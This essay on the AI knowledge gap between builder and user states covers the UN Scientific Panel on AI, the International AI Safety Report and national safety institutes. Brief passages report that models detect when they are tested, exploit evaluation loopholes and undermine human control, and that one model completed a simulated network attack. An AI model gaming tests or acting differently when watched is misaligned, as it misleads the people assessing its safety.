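# Agreeing on AI Risk Between Countries That Build AI and Countries That Only Use It

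## The gap between states that build AI and states that use it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which can write working software, reason about scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build almost all of them. Nearly all of those companies have their headquarters in the United States and China, the main builder states. Almost every other country is a user state, where people and firms use frontier AI from elsewhere and nobody can build it. Some user states can test the systems, but most cannot, so their governments depend on what companies, foreign agencies or outside experts tell them about the risks.

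Since 2023, governments have tried to give all states a common scientific account of AI's risks. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is an expert review that began after a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The United Nations has its own body of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. Governments that cannot inspect frontier AI have to decide whether to believe these reports without being able to check them, and builder states have to decide whether to accept an account they do not control.

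### What user states cannot find out

The knowledge gap is the difference between what builder states and their companies know about AI systems and what user states can find out. It has three parts, and closing one does little to close the other two.

One part of the gap is access to AI systems and to the results of developers' tests on them. Anyone can put questions to a model that is on public sale, but testing it before release requires the company's consent, and looking inside it requires much more cooperation. The UN Panel gives the example of a classifier, a small program that researchers train on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is answering honestly. Outsiders can run one on a closed model only if the developer lets them read that activity. The Panel also found that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share", and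 that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products.

Another part of the gap is in skill and computing power. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, including whether its safeguards hold. Many evaluations used to be lists of questions, which are cheap to run. Models now answer nearly everything correctly on a growing number of these lists, sometimes because the answers were in their training data, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Evaluators have therefore moved towards simulated environments in which a model has to complete a whole task. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and studies their risks, has a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In April 2026 it found that a preview of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could complete the attack in three out of ten attempts.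 No earlier model had completed it. Few governments employ people who could design such a test or judge the quality of one designed by others.

Laboratory tests in London or San Francisco cannot show what AI does in a given country. The UN Panel cites two studies of employment. One found that US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while the other found effects near zero on jobs, hours and wages in Denmark. A labour minister in Ghana would find it hard to know which result to plan for, and the wider literature offers little help because most of it covers rich, English-speaking settings, large firms and formal work. Local knowledge also matters for fraud. The Panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money in local languages, which safeguards built around other patterns of use may miss.

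The builders mostly lack this local knowledge too, which sets it apart from the rest of the gap. A developer has logs of how people use its product, but the hospital records, payrolls and police files that would show the consequences are in the user state, if anyone has collected them.

Britain shows that a state can have the skill to test AI models and still lack reliable access to them. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, rates the overall capacity of Britain's AI Security Institute above that of its American counterpart. Yet the institute did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 to test before its release on 1 September 2026, although comparable American organisations did, according to a Financial Times story relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. This could have been an exception,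 as the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only days earlier. But on 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. Its testers were as skilled in September as in April, when they had access to the Mythos preview. Even with full access, ministers would have learned about the model's hacking ability but next to nothing about AI's effects on British jobs or schools.

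User states are not necessarily poor. Germany's cybersecurity agency talked with Anthropic about the first Mythos model and learned something about how it works, but could not test it, The Decoder reported. The European Union's agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had released a newer version. In June, an American export restriction had temporarily cut foreign users off from Mythos 5 entirely. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, suggests that American security concerns may now keep more frontier AI out of Europe than European regulation does. Some rich user states also control things the builders need. ASML, a European company, dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. This gives those states real bargaining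 power, but it doesn't let them see inside a model.

Rich user states can afford to buy the technical skill they lack, but most have not. According to the UN Panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology, and most countries, whatever their income, cannot assess frontier models themselves.

### Where the concentration figures come from

The UN Panel's report has become the usual reference for figures on how far AI-building states lead. The Panel took each figure from an earlier source, and these sources are often older or narrower than a reader would guess.

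The Panel reports 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, with 91% of the total coming from private firms. These figures come from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), which uses a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's staff pick models by hand that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or drew many citations, so the list is neither a complete count nor a ranking of the most capable systems. A model whose authors work in several countries can count once for each country.

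The totals also change because Epoch AI keeps adding models after the year ends. Stanford HAI's April edition of the chapter used the list as of 12 February 2026 and had 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. The figures of 59 and 35 come from a later update. The ratio hardly changed, which is a reason to give it more weight than the counts. In the April edition, private firms account for 87 of 95 models, or 91.6%. The figure of 13 for the rest of the world is harder to trace. Stanford's April chart of selected places has five models from South Korea and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong, and the highlights of the update give totals only for the United States and China.

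According to the Panel, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, 15% is in China and 10% is everywhere else. A cluster is a large group of specialised chips that work together to train or run AI models. The shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched company announcements and other public records for systems in operation up to March 2025. They estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but believe the division between countries is broadly representative. The shares are based on where clusters are located. Because a firm in Paris can rent a cluster in Texas, they are a rough guide to who controls the hardware and a less reliable guide to who uses it.

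Epoch AI found about the same shares in May 2025, but even those figures are old for this industry. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, it more than doubled between March and December 2025, and over half of the capacity at the end of the year would have been added after Pilz and colleagues stopped collecting data.

More recent figures measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, counting the chips they own in any country. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's list of models on a public dashboard, found in August 2026 that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models on that list. The Panel's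 figures are therefore less reliable on date and coverage than they look, but the lead they show appears on every measure.

The last figure needs more care because it covers only seven initiatives, all outside the UN. The UN Panel writes that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in major AI governance discussions. It cites *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which credits the number to an earlier group of UN advisers. Those advisers made the count for the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). They looked at the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and a Council of Europe treaty. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none.

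That finding is narrower than the Panel's wording suggests. A state cannot simply decide to join the G7 or the G20, so the count partly measures membership of small clubs. The UN's advisers note in a footnote that they left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, in which the missing countries did take part. The count also dates from 2024, before the UN had a standing forum on AI open to every member. It is still good evidence that most countries did not belong to the bodies that acted first on AI.

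### What a scientific assessment is for

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts review existing research for governments and set out what researchers know, dispute and have yet to learn. The best-known producer of such reports is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An early example for AI is the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report. Its 75 contributors were open about their disagreements. On the speed of future progress, for instance, they wrote that some experts thought a slowdown by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or even likely.

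The experts who write an assessment run no evaluations of their own, which limits what they can do about the knowledge gap. They can lend their expertise to governments that have none, but they cannot inspect a closed model. If nobody has studied how AI affects farm credit in Laos, they also have no research on it to review.

They also have to decide under time pressure. The UN Panel describes an evidence dilemma in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may get it only after the time to decide has passed. For example, the Panel considers that AI is lowering the level of expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but lists the actual size of the risk among the things science cannot yet settle. Restricting models now could hold back useful medical research over a threat that turns out to be small, while waiting for clear proof could mean acting only after an outbreak.

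The rapid progress of AI makes this worse. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that holds, the tasks become three to eight times as long from one annual report to the next. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to remedies such as tracking how systems behave after release and requiring companies to report incidents. User states are still worse placed than builders because they usually learn of the evidence later.

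An assessment also has to persuade people, and most writers on this question borrow from research on environmental science. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, David Cash and colleagues (2003) asked why some scientific advice influences decisions while other advice, just as sound, does not. They named three qualities. Credibility is whether users see the evidence and arguments as scientifically sound. Legitimacy is whether they see the process as fair, unbiased and respectful of their values and interests. Salience, or relevance, is whether they think the advice addresses the questions they face. Since all three depend on the audience, people in Washington may accept a report that people in Nairobi reject.

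Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to raise one of the three often lower another. This can happen with AI because most people with first-hand knowledge of frontier systems work for the companies that sell them or live in the countries that host those companies. A panel full of these people gains technical credibility, but to everyone else it looks as if the builders are assessing their own work. If the seats are spread across the world, as the UN did when it took two of its panel's 40 members from the United States and two from China, more governments will think the process fair, but some specialists will ask which members have worked on a frontier model.

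Making a report relevant to governments can conflict with keeping it credible and its procedure fair. The questions ministers most want answered tend to have the thinnest evidence. The UN Panel says openly that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of AI's effects on labour markets, which protects its credibility but gives a labour ministry little help. Fair procedure can also make a report less useful, because the more governments and experts a draft must satisfy, the longer it takes and the more it leaves out. The General Assembly resolution behind the Panel limits it to non-military uses of AI. That limit may have helped win agreement among states, but it prevents the Panel from telling governments anything about autonomous weapons.

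The trade-offs between the three are not fixed. A Kenyan economist on a panel might make it look fairer in Nairobi and also catch a mistake about informal work that nobody else would have noticed, which would improve all three. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### Timeline

In November 2023 the summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the report that Bengio chairs, and an interim version followed in May 2024. In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations, according to the OECD (2025). The Compact committed them to setting up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, a regular meeting of all states on AI governance. General Assembly resolution 79/325 created both in August 2025, and the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026. At the launch of the Panel's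 preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*). The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The second is due in New York in May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report is due before then.

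## The case for one scientific panel open to every state

Supporters of the UN Panel want a single group of scientists to give every government the same account of AI at the same time. Secretary-General António Guterres has argued that this would let states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) uses the same phrase to describe what the Panel could offer all countries. Danish works at the South Centre, a think tank that belongs to developing countries.

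The G77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates together at the UN, has supported the idea since talks on the Panel's design opened in January 2025. In its first statement, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a panel "able to better inform Member States" so that they could take up AI's opportunities. Many governments made the same case on 19 June 2026, when the Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly. The record of that meeting, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), is unofficial and was transcribed automatically. It mixes speakers' own English with interpreters' and has some obvious errors, such as a reference to the Panel having 42 members, so delegates' exact words may have differed.

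### The argument

The argument for a single panel starts with governments' dependence on AI companies for information. Morocco's delegate told the Assembly that until now they had learned about AI from the companies that create it. A health ministry considering a diagnostic tool will hear about its accuracy from the vendor, but seldom from anyone who has measured it in hospitals like the ministry's own. Uganda's delegate made the related complaint that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems themselves.

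Published research only partly corrects for this. Tony Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, now works at an American think tank. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he writes that heavy industry funding skews AI research towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. A panel that reviews existing research takes on some of that skew. But it can compare a company's results with everyone else's and point out where only the company has results, which a government without specialists cannot do.

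A single panel also saves effort, because nearly all the work of an assessment lies in writing it. According to Bengio, most of the Panel's 40 members had two or three meetings a week while they drafted their first report. Sharing the finished report with all 193 UN member states took almost no extra effort. If every member state wanted its own panel of this size, they would need 7,720 experts in total. The UN's open call drew a little over 2,600 applicants, enough for about 65 such panels even if every applicant were qualified.

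At the launch on 1 July, Guterres said that the assessment was going to every government that morning and was open to the public, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Sharing it has some costs, mainly translation. Early in the talks on the Panel's design, the diplomats leading them proposed that the Panel publish in all six official UN languages with accessible summaries, in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The resolution that created the Panel does not require this.

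Finally, common facts would help governments identify what they disagree about. South Korea's delegate described the Global Dialogue as the place to exchange perspectives and the Panel as the scientific foundation that informs it, and said governance should be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven". Suppose one government wants companies to report serious AI incidents to an international body and another thinks national reporting is enough. If each has its own figures for how often incidents happen, neither can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about policy. With a common estimate, even one with a wide range, they would be left to argue about sovereignty and cost, which diplomats know how to negotiate.

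Ressa offered some support for the idea that countries can agree on facts this way. She told the Assembly that members from different countries had found it "remarkably easy" to agree on the overwhelming majority of issues. But she was describing her own panel, and scientists agree more easily than the governments that read their work. Facts and choices are also harder to separate than the argument suggests, because somebody has to decide which facts to look for, and states' requests for evidence reflect their political priorities. India's delegate warned that risks should not become the Panel's sole focus, and Morocco asked it to report what AI does for development. The European Union proposed nine subjects for shorter papers, from cybersecurity to children.

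None of this strictly requires the United Nations. Countries could copy a good report from a national agency just as easily. Supporters prefer the UN because they think more governments will accept its findings. In February 2026, Kenya, South Korea and Britain co-hosted a meeting of diplomats, officials and experts on the subject. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), the United Nations Foundation's summary of the meeting, describes the UN as the only forum where all countries have an equal seat to discuss AI's opportunities and risks. An American agency that warned the world about Chinese models, or a Chinese agency that warned about American ones, would invite suspicion that it was serving its country's exporters. The same warning from a panel of 40 people from 33 countries is harder to dismiss on those grounds. China, itself a builder state, told the Assembly in June that it supported the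 Panel as a bridge between science and policy and between North and South.

### How the UN Panel is built

The UN General Assembly founded the Panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue. Its co-chairs also update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

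The Panel is "non-prescriptive", meaning that it makes no policy recommendations. Bengio defended this in June, arguing that a panel that gave advice would very quickly become politicised and struggle to stick to the evidence. Under this approach, the Panel supplies findings, and governments bring their preferences and values to the Global Dialogue. Switzerland and India supported this division. The G77 and China asked at the same meeting whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China, Kenya and the Philippines also spoke of recommendations. Governments still expected different things from the resolution ten months after adopting it by consensus.

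The resolution also excludes military AI from the Panel's work, but many AI capabilities have both military and civilian uses. Bengio told delegates that the Panel had left out military applications but still covered the use of AI in cyberattacks, since criminals and terrorists can launch those too. In practice, the exclusion seems to depend on who is using a system and for what, because armies and criminals can both use the same ability to find software flaws.

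The UN recruited members through an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it brought in over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, so roughly one applicant in 65 got a seat. Guterres recommended a list of 40 names, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The resolution told him to choose on these grounds:

- outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, with an interdisciplinary perspective;
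- balance between regions and between men and women;
- candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, including developing countries;
- "due consideration" for people whom member states had nominated.

No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as a company or university, and UN employees cannot serve. The nationality cap matters most for the countries that build AI, since the United States and China each have two members already.

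Members serve for three years in their personal capacity, so they do not speak for a government or an employer. They had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they applied, and must keep those disclosures current. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio of Canada and Ressa of the Philippines became co-chairs on 3 March 2026.

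The members then had about four months to write a first report. Bengio described to the Assembly how they went about it. They split into seven working groups:

1. the science of AI;
2. its uses in fields such as health, education and agriculture;
3. economic effects, including work and development;
4. security and the environment;
5. human rights, information and democracy;
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
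7. management practices, capacity-building and reliability.

Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the content.

In April the Panel met in person in Madrid. Spain had offered to host on the day the Panel's members were appointed (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). Discussions in Madrid led to a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, that made urgent decisions between plenary meetings. Bengio called the meeting vital and asked governments to keep funding such meetings.

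He had to ask because the resolution gives the Panel no budget line of its own. The Secretary-General must provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates". The resolution also encourages states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily and publicly, including for the travel of people from developing countries. The G77 and China demanded the wording on publicity, which an early draft had left out. Public contributions let outsiders see who is paying, but this would not stop an AI company from becoming an important donor to the body that assesses its products.

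The secretariat arranges meetings and provides any other support the Panel asks for. The UN's digital technology office coordinates it, with staff from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and UNESCO. The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval.

Ressa said members had discussed thematic briefs on the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and AI in space, courts and financial markets. Briefs can come out faster than annual reports, but Oweke points out that they go through less scientific scrutiny. Members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide in its 82nd session, which begins in 2027, whether the Panel's terms of reference continue.

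### The negotiation over independence

Costa Rica and Spain led eight months of talks on the resolution, and the hardest question was how much say governments should have in the Panel. In its February statement, the Group of 77 (2025), the developing countries' bloc, asked for a structure close to the IPCC's, with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau (the leadership committee) elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists who would go through a similar nomination and review process. In their elements paper, Costa Rica and Spain instead suggested that a selection committee oversee open nominations. In March the Group of 77 (2025) "strongly" rejected the committee as unnecessary.

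The two facilitators tried several compromises. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), from a civil-society project that followed the talks, describes a first draft with two bodies. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it. By 15 May the proposal was for a single panel of 40, appointed by a committee of 20. States would elect half the committee, and the Secretary-General would name the rest. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) also reports a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and provide input.

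This was the closest any draft came to the channel that developing countries wanted, and it lasted less than three weeks. The next version, of 4 June, dropped the plenary and the committee and had the Secretary-General propose all 40 names. It also introduced the word "non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

The remaining dispute was over a few clauses. The June draft, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), gave "due consideration" to state nominations but only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. The third version made disclosure compulsory and limited each nationality to two members. The fourth version, dated 17 July, removed the provision on state nominations and the nationality limit, and instead capped the number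 of members with the same affiliation. The final resolution restored both provisions and kept the affiliation cap.

Oweke, one of the negotiators, writes that the bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, along with a greater role in nominating experts. He says the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The bloc's own statements went further and asked for a full plenary and an elected bureau, so "tenuous link" may describe its final position better than its opening one.

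The bloc justified government involvement as a balance "between political legitimacy and scientific credibility". A user state with few AI researchers has little informal influence over a scientific body. Its experts are less likely to know the people who choose the members or to have the publications needed to win an open competition, so nomination by their government may be their best route in. A government that has helped set the questions is also more likely to get answers it can use, and will find it harder to reject them later. The IPCC works roughly this way. Governments help define its questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. From Kenya's perspective, if governments have no formal role in a panel, officials in New York choose the experts and everyone else just receives a finished report.

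Richer states thought a fair process was one that no government could influence. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the European Union said it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. France's delegate told the co-chairs in June 2026 that their legitimacy would depend on detachment from "power and money". Even a small user state has good reason to want this independence. A plenary open to Uganda would also have been open to the United States and China, which have larger delegations, more technical staff and far more to lose from an unwelcome finding, so governments would not have had equal influence.

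The pace of AI was another reason to prefer the richer states' design. Oweke says that an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and that approval has become harder as climate change has grown more political. The G77 and China wanted annual reports and quarterly digests from their IPCC-style panel. If governments had also approved the text line by line, it is hard to see how the Panel could have kept to that schedule. A plenary that only suggested questions would have taken much less time, so speed is a weaker objection to the May draft than to a full copy of the IPCC.

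The structure set out in the resolution is much closer to what the richer states wanted. Developing countries got the clause on nominations, a co-chair, the cap on nationalities and the sessions at which the General Assembly gives its views. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus in August but said that nobody should mistake its flexibility for "a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". It listed capacity-building and meaningful participation in nominations among those priorities.

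Governments disagreed much less about keeping technology companies at a distance. They also wanted protection from UN agencies, which compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donor money. Oweke writes that member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office and preferred to draw on the whole UN system. The first draft named that office, ITU and UNESCO. Later drafts omitted the names, and the resolution refers only to "system-wide capacities", including an inter-agency working group. The digital office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, which has staff from ITU and UNESCO.

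Oweke calls the resolution "vague" and says governments settled for it because they could not agree on a fuller set of principles. Its largest omission is a process for deciding the Panel's procedures. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides how experts prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. The UN Panel has no plenary, so its members had to work out most of their own rules during the same few months they were writing their first report. On the day they were appointed, Britain urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreement, and to publish the result. In June its delegate was still asking whether they would publish their methodology.

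The resolution requires Panel members to disclose their interests but does not specify who examines the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or when a conflict of interest should make a member withdraw from a discussion. In its *EU Statement* at the June briefing, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) called for safeguards to keep organisations affiliated with members out of the Panel's internal deliberations, and asked how the Panel managed conflicts in practice. Ressa listed confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents, and said members raised concerns about undue influence openly among themselves. This is a reasonable start for a new body, but it leaves members to police their own conflicts.

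### Access to the report and the ability to use it

The argument that a shared panel puts countries on an equal footing is strongest on access. Every government could read the preliminary report on the day it came out, without buying it or signing an agreement with a company. The United Nations also says that simultaneous release supports "informed and equitable participation" in the Global Dialogue, whatever a country's level of technological development, but such participation requires more than a published document.

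The Panel's report appeared on a Wednesday, and the first Dialogue opened in Geneva the following Monday. A government with a team of AI specialists could divide up the chapters and have a briefing ready for its minister. A small mission whose one digital-policy diplomat also covers trade could not do the same in five days. South Korea had asked for the report ahead of the Dialogue so that delegations could arrive prepared, and Pakistan had asked for early notice of its scope. Longer notice would help everyone, especially small missions, and would place little burden on the Panel.

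Other differences would remain even with a better timetable. To act on a finding about automated fraud, for example, a government needs people who can judge whether it applies at home, local data to check it against and a regulator with the power to respond. The Group of 77 foresaw part of this problem and asked that the Panel be able to commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly for developing countries, but the resolution confines the Panel to existing research. Danish argues that global averages hide much of the detail that developing countries need for their own policies, and Morocco's delegate said that for whole countries there was hardly any data. The Panel's report therefore contains less about those countries than about Germany.

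The bloc also asked for fellowships or training programmes modelled on the IPCC's scholarships. In the resolution, this request became a paragraph that says the Panel's work will contribute to capacity-building and encourages UN agencies to take it into account, but provides no programme or funding.

Supporters can fairly reply that states should have equal access to the report even if some can make better use of it. A government with no experts of its own may learn more from it than one whose safety institute already knew most of the contents, and even a partial understanding is better than relying on a vendor's marketing. This argument is plausible for general knowledge, such as what AI agents can now do or which safeguards tend to fail, but less so for decisions that require expert judgement, where well-staffed governments can do more with the same report.

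The ban on recommendations is also hardest on the states with the least capacity. A ministry with economists and engineers can turn a neutral finding into a list of options. Algeria's delegate asked the co-chairs where developing countries with limited resources should focus to avoid missing out on AI. Under resolution 79/325, the Panel can describe what other countries have tried and how well it worked, but it cannot tell Algeria what to do first. Guterres seemed to recognise this gap when he launched the report, saying he would soon propose ways to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI.

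## The case for assessments led by technical experts and safety institutes

Some governments and researchers care most about who writes an assessment, because equal access to a report is of little use if the report is wrong. They trust an assessment when its authors understand how frontier AI works and no government can change the text. They welcome broad membership as long as it doesn't weaken either condition.

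Supporters of expert-led assessments argue that expertise is scarce and mostly found in a handful of countries. The UN Panel's cap on nationalities limits it to two Americans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues has no such cap, and 11 of the 33 people who wrote it under Bengio list American employers. A strict quota might have kept some of them out. Governments also have a stake in the findings. A builder state may want softer wording about its companies, and a user state may not want a finding that its regulators have fallen behind. On this view, officials should be able to comment on a draft but not rewrite it.

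Britain, the European Union and Switzerland share much of this view and also back the UN Panel. There, Britain has asked for published methods, the EU has stressed scientific independence, and Switzerland has supported keeping findings separate from policy advice. Britain has contributed the most to expert-led assessment. Its government commissioned Bengio's report and hosts the secretariat, and it coordinates the international network of safety institutes, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The EU and Switzerland each nominate an adviser to the report, but only the EU belongs to the network, through its AI Office. All three seem to want a technical assessment alongside the UN's broader one, and Bengio presents the two as complementary.

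### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures for the first report, gives the chair most of the power. The chair decides the scope, picks the writers and makes the final decisions on content and wording.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member. Advisers comment on drafts but have no vote, and Bengio and colleagues describe their contribution as technical feedback only. Under the 2024 rules, the chair seeks consensus among them and decides alone if he cannot get it. An adviser who still disagrees can ask for a footnote or a note in an appendix, and the interim report of May 2024 had a section for such differing views. British officials were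 to review the rules before later reports, but the UK government's public notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still offered the right of dissent after an update in July 2025. Once the report is out, advisers are also responsible for promoting its findings at home.

Other designs give politics a larger role. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) that the UN's scientists answer to an advisory council. The council would approve the final text of the report and could revise its language, with each amendment requiring a two-thirds majority. The stated purpose was to secure political buy-in. Neither Bengio's report nor the UN Panel works this way.

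Outside experts read early drafts of the parts of the 2026 edition that covered their subjects. A full draft then went to the government nominees, to 24 senior academics and specialists, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers can use this review to correct factual errors. They can also press for gentler wording, but the writers are free to refuse.

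The report's independence from governments is limited because it depends on Britain's restraint. Britain's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the British state owns the copyright. Britain has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home for it, according to the UK government (2025). In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that Britain's agreement to the writers' complete independence mattered to him. Nothing suggests that Britain has broken that promise.

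The United States no longer backs the report. A Commerce Department official sat on the advisory panel for the interim report, and the UK government counted the United States among the more than 30 countries that had mandated the January 2025 edition. The 2026 list of nominating countries includes China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. Their reasons remain unclear. The report lost little expertise, since American academics wrote much of it and American companies reviewed it. Governments that back the report by nominating an adviser do not thereby endorse its findings, as a disclaimer in the report makes clear.

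### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. They consider only its "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what such systems can do, and sort these into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects.

The experts' evidence on malicious use is strongest where attacks have already happened. Criminals and groups with links to states were using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The experts could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They had less evidence on biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, but this does not show that a novice could succeed.

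The malfunction finding with the widest consequences is that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. Using evidence from before December 2025, the writers also judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), described AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing.

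The systemic effects were harder to determine. Early data showed no change in overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for new workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Tens of millions of people used AI "companion" apps, and a small share showed signs of growing loneliness.

At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, but access was very unequal. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Models also do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and risks may take different forms in different countries.

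For a government in a country with low AI adoption, the International AI Safety Report's account is thin and has become thinner. The 2024 interim report had sections on the "global AI divide" and the concentration of the AI market, but the 2026 edition's table of contents lists neither. The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio says he narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work. He also argues that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest. This division of work is reasonable, provided that governments read both reports.

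Annual editions go out of date quickly, so the team also issues shorter updates, including two between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November 2025, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

### New test results from the safety institutes

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing research, so if nobody has tested whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Kiswahili, it has no study to cite. Safety institutes can run that test themselves.

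Ten governments and bodies with such institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Every member except the United States is a user state or, in the EU's case, a union of mostly user states. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not rich. China, India and Brazil are not members.

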